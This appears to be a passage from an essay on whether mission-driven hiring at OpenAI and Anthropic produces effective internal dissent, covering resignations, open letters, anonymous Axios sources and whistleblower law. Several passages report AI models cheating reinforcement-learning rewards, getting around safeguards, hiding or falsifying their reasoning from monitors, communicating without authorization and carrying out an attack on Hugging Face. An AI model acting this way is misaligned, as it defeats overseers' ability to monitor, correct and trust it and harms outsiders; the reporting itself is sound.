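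Todor Markov, one of the twelve, called OpenAI's charter a smoke screen, "something to attract and retain idealistic talent", that placed no real check on the company's growth. Goldman (2025) quotes his declaration in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*. Markov said Altman had lied to staff about the exit agreements, and he inferred that Altman was probably not sincere about the charter either.

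If Markov is right, a mission can attract better people to a company without improving what the company does. However, when he made the statement he was working for Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI for the same idealistic recruits. He also had a financial reason not to make it, since a large share of his savings was in OpenAI equity and he told Goldman that he could lose a lot of money if Musk won. OpenAI did not comment on the allegations about Altman, but said its nonprofit would stay and its mission would not change. The judge declined to accept the brief because it contained factual assertions and did not help with the legal questions she was deciding.

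Campbell, who was also one of the twelve, later gave evidence in person. She had worked on the AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of AGI and was particularly worried about a few companies controlling most of the world's AI capabilities. At the end of 2024 OpenAI told her it was dissolving the team. Its members could look for other jobs at the company, but she found none that would let her continue the work, so she left. She thought the mission would be hard to achieve without that work.

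During cross-examination, OpenAI's side pointed out that AI development requires enormous computing power, which OpenAI obtained through deals with Microsoft. Campbell accepted that commercial products needed that computing power but said the mission did not necessarily need it. A test of how strongly employees believe in the mission would not have detected this disagreement about what the mission required.

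### Team closures and resignations in 2026

In early 2026 OpenAI broke up another team with a similar purpose, its mission alignment team, and moved the seven employees to other teams. OpenAI had created the team in 2024 to promote the goal of making AGI benefit everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that Achiam, who led the team, became OpenAI's "chief futurist". The closures remove jobs whose holders are paid to raise awkward questions, but they don't prove that OpenAI was doing less about risk, because a company can close a safety team and spread its work more widely.

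Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic the same month. He had joined two years earlier to contribute to AI safety, and had worked on defenses against AI-assisted bioterrorism. He posted his letter to colleagues online in *Why I Left Anthropic*. In it, he praises their kindness and their willingness to make difficult decisions, but writes that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, and that the organization constantly faced pressure "to set aside what matters most".

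Sharma gives no example of a bad decision and no estimate of any risk, and his worries extend well beyond AI. He says he wrote about the pressures in more detail in internal documents, including one on strengthening Anthropic's safety mission through transparency and accountability. Confidentiality agreements prevent him from sharing them. The public has no way to find out whether Anthropic adopted his proposals or ignored them.

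Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September drew far more attention. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, mostly at OpenAI. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Nolan (2026) reports his judgment that neither company was acting responsibly. Coxon said that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

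Coxon thinks Anthropic's employees see the danger of AI clearly but keep building it because they also believe their company is the right one to do so. This differs from the usual criticism that employees underrate the danger. Coxon said there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help to justify pushing ahead. If he is right, Anthropic's staff may overrate the danger from rivals, which would make their own work look safer by comparison.

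Coxon left Anthropic after only four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He therefore probably did not speak out to raise the value of his Anthropic shares, although he still held equity in OpenAI. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he feared that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners in the future.

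Two current employees publicly agreed with part of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", in a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

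Hubinger was talking about Anthropic's own lack of a plan, which counts against critics' expectation that employees who believe in a company's mission will go easy on it. His number is also no lower than that of AI researchers in general. Nolan compares it with a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 10% chance that humanity would lose control of AI, resulting in extinction or something similarly bad. Hubinger's figure is more alarming because it covers only ten years, while the survey question had no time limit.

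Employees sometimes issue public warnings that their management supports. Willison (2026) reports that the July 2026 appeal to the US government about pacing automated AI research had 1,324 signatures, including Amodei's. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An employee who signed was agreeing with management rather than dissenting, and was asking the government to act. The appeal and the 2023 letter each gathered many more names than the "Right to Warn" letter, which had thirteen signatures and asked the companies themselves to give something up.

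### What employees told Axios in November 2026

The most recent case involves people who have not left, or at least have not said so publicly. Mills (2026) reported on November 24, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' most powerful internal models can be safely released. She cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates.

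The sources said that both companies have models far stronger than anything they sell, and that these models have been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Part of the problem is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for passing tests. More capable models are better at earning the reward by cheating, which can include getting around safeguards. The other part is that monitors have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. According to the sources, the most advanced models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a misleading version.

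Some insiders think the problems can be fixed, while others think the companies should stop training new models. Insiders also debate whether to keep future models for internal use, perhaps while selling access to some of their capabilities through specialized products for science or business.

Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are, and researchers with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. A spokesperson for Anthropic said "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company may slow down or hold back even when this is costly. For example, the spokesperson said Anthropic had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

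Anthropic makes a good point about internal use. Unreleased models carried out the attack on Hugging Face, so withholding a model from customers does not prevent such incidents. Withholding a model would also deprive outsiders of evidence. METR was willing to accept Anthropic's rating of Opus 4.6 partly because the public had used the model for months without a serious problem, and a model that stays inside the company can't build up such a record.

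Mills' report is good evidence that some people inside companies that recruit with a mission remain concerned, but it can't show how common the concern is. Even if all two dozen sources worked at Anthropic, they would be less than half a percent of its 5,300 employees. Some may not work for either company, since Mills also spoke to outsiders. Worried employees are also more likely than satisfied ones to talk to a reporter. Because the sources are anonymous, nobody can compare those who joined for the mission with those who joined for the pay.

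The complaint about executives conflicts with Marks' impression that senior staff worry most. Both could be true if he meant senior researchers and the sources meant the people who run the business. Coxon suggested another explanation, that executives and senior researchers sound more measured in the press than in private. Or the executives may agree with the sources about the danger but disagree about how to respond. Altman publicly praised his chief scientist's proposal for limits on AI development, and Amodei has called for a slower pace, so neither is likely to be unaware of the risks. An employee who sees the company continue anyway may conclude that the executives never heard the warnings.

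### Whether the warnings came true

| Case | Did the mission attract them? | What they feared | Has it happened? | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders, 2021 | Apparently | Little public record | Hard to judge | OpenAI carried on |
| Letter for Altman, 2023 | Many, though money was also at stake | The board would wreck the company | Untested, since he returned | Changed its board |
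| OpenAI safety staff, 2024 | Yes, in Campbell's case | Products would crowd out safety | Disputed; more teams closed | Created a board committee |
| "Right to Warn", 2024 | They believed in the technology | Companies would hide serious risks | The exit agreements were real | OpenAI had just dropped its equity threat |
| Sharma, 2026 | Yes | Pressure would override values | He gave no checkable example | Not known |
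| Coxon, 2026 | Not clear | Racing would lead to cut corners | Too early to say | No change clearly due to him |
| Axios' sources, 2026 | Not known | Uncontrollable models; profit before safety | Too early to say | Both described new precautions |

Hardly anyone in these disputes named an event, a probability and a date. Hubinger came closest, but his forecast is hard to test because nobody would be left to check it if AI killed everyone, and he already considered survival more likely. These cases are therefore much better evidence about whether people speak up than about whether their risk judgments are calibrated.

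The clearest example of a warning sign that preceded real trouble involved an internal team at OpenAI, not a whistleblower. In a September 2026 letter to Amodei, the congressman Greg Casar cites OpenAI's admission, in its own report on the summer's incidents, that the team noticed in late May that the company's models were communicating without authorization, but nobody escalated its significance. The attack on Hugging Face followed in July.

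It isn't clear why the news stopped there. The team may not have realized how serious the behavior was, or it may have lacked a rule for when to alert senior managers. Either could have happened without anyone acting out of loyalty, greed or fear. Casar also complained that Anthropic had not fully answered his question about whether anyone had warned it of such an incident. Anthropic's earliest case dated from April and went unnoticed for about three months. The company began its search two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

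Concern grew after these events. A source told Axios that the Hugging Face attack had started a broader shift in how the companies think about scaling safely (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). This suggests that staff were responding to evidence, though a well-calibrated company would ideally have started worrying after the May observation, before any outsider was harmed.

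### What stays private

Public disputes are a biased sample of all disputes. If an employee objects to a release and managers fix the problem, the employee usually has no reason to resign and reporters have no story. Suppose staff at one company raise 100 safety concerns in a year and managers resolve 90 of them, while staff at another raise 20 and managers resolve ten. Each company has ten unresolved disputes, and if one in ten leads to a public resignation, each has one resignation. The two companies would look the same from outside, although the first resolved 90% of its concerns and the second resolved half.

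Nolan observes that Anthropic had largely avoided public rebukes like those OpenAI has received. Defenders of mission-driven hiring could take this as a sign that Anthropic listens to its staff. Critics could reply that its staff are too loyal to complain in public, or that believers hesitate to hurt a company they think the world depends on. The number of resignations is consistent with both the defenders' and the critics' explanations.

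People who stay are also harder to hear from. Those who do speak tend either to be senior enough to feel secure, as Hubinger and Marks presumably are, or to have a reason to defend the company. Achiam, one of the few long-serving employees to have testified under oath, told the court that OpenAI was deeply committed to safety and its mission. When one of Musk's lawyers then asked about his equity, he agreed that it had been worth more than $10 million. The money doesn't make his testimony false, but Coxon's criticism is easier to believe because he lost something by making it.

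A company that does not screen for mission would make a useful comparison, but there is little evidence. Google, an established business with many products, has also had dissent. Axios notes that some Google researchers have resigned over AI safety after years of work there. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand employees of the two companies urged them to resist US military pressure to loosen limits on its use of AI. So employees can object on principle at a company without Anthropic's reputation for testing applicants' beliefs. But these reports don't establish how Google's AI teams select people, and researchers who care about safety may choose to work there even if Google does not screen for mission.

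If Coxon's description is right, OpenAI's staff take the danger less seriously than Anthropic's, though the difference is one of degree. OpenAI was nevertheless the first of the two to slow down. In August 2026 it slowed the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the "critical" threshold in its safety framework. Days later, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) calls this a reversal of the companies' usual roles. However, OpenAI had a different model and threshold, and a more embarrassing incident to recover from, so the comparison is very weak evidence about hiring.

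### Reporting channels and legal protection

On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic describes three channels employees can use to raise concerns internally. They are an emergency system for incidents involving potentially harmful uses of its services, a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for reporting possible violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company promises confidentiality so that employees can speak without fear of retaliation.

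The anonymous channel is the narrowest in scope. It suits someone who knows that the company skipped a test it had promised to run. But an employee who thinks the policy is too weak, or that the whole race is a mistake, has no violation to report. Coxon's concern was of this kind, as were most of the concerns that reached Mills. That employee can use the general forum, but Anthropic does not describe it as anonymous. Its description of the channels also gives no figures on how many reports the company receives or how often they change a decision.

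Anthropic also sends its risk reports to its board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Circulating unredacted reports widely among staff adds a different kind of check, because any reader may know about something the report left out. For example, the employee whose missing answer Anthropic counted as a "no" in the Opus 4.6 survey would have been well placed to spot the error. METR used this idea in 2025 when it asked whether anyone had blown the whistle about Anthropic's sabotage report. The check works only if readers are willing to embarrass colleagues by pointing out an omission, and loyalty may make them reluctant to do so.

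California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI that took effect in January 2026, addresses part of the "Right to Warn" signatories' complaint. It protects employees who report that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, even if the company has broken no other law. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone with authority inside the company. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give the person who reported a concern monthly updates. They must inform their officers and directors of such reports at least quarterly, which in principle addresses the fear that concerns never reach a company's leaders.

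The protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a researcher who trains models may not qualify. It does not cover telling a journalist. A general fear that competition will eventually lead companies to cut corners is probably not specific enough to be covered.

Little is known about how often employees have used these protections. From 2027 the attorney general must publish anonymized totals each year, which should give outsiders their first regular count. As with error rates in the hospital wards Edmondson studied, a rise in reports would not necessarily mean more danger.
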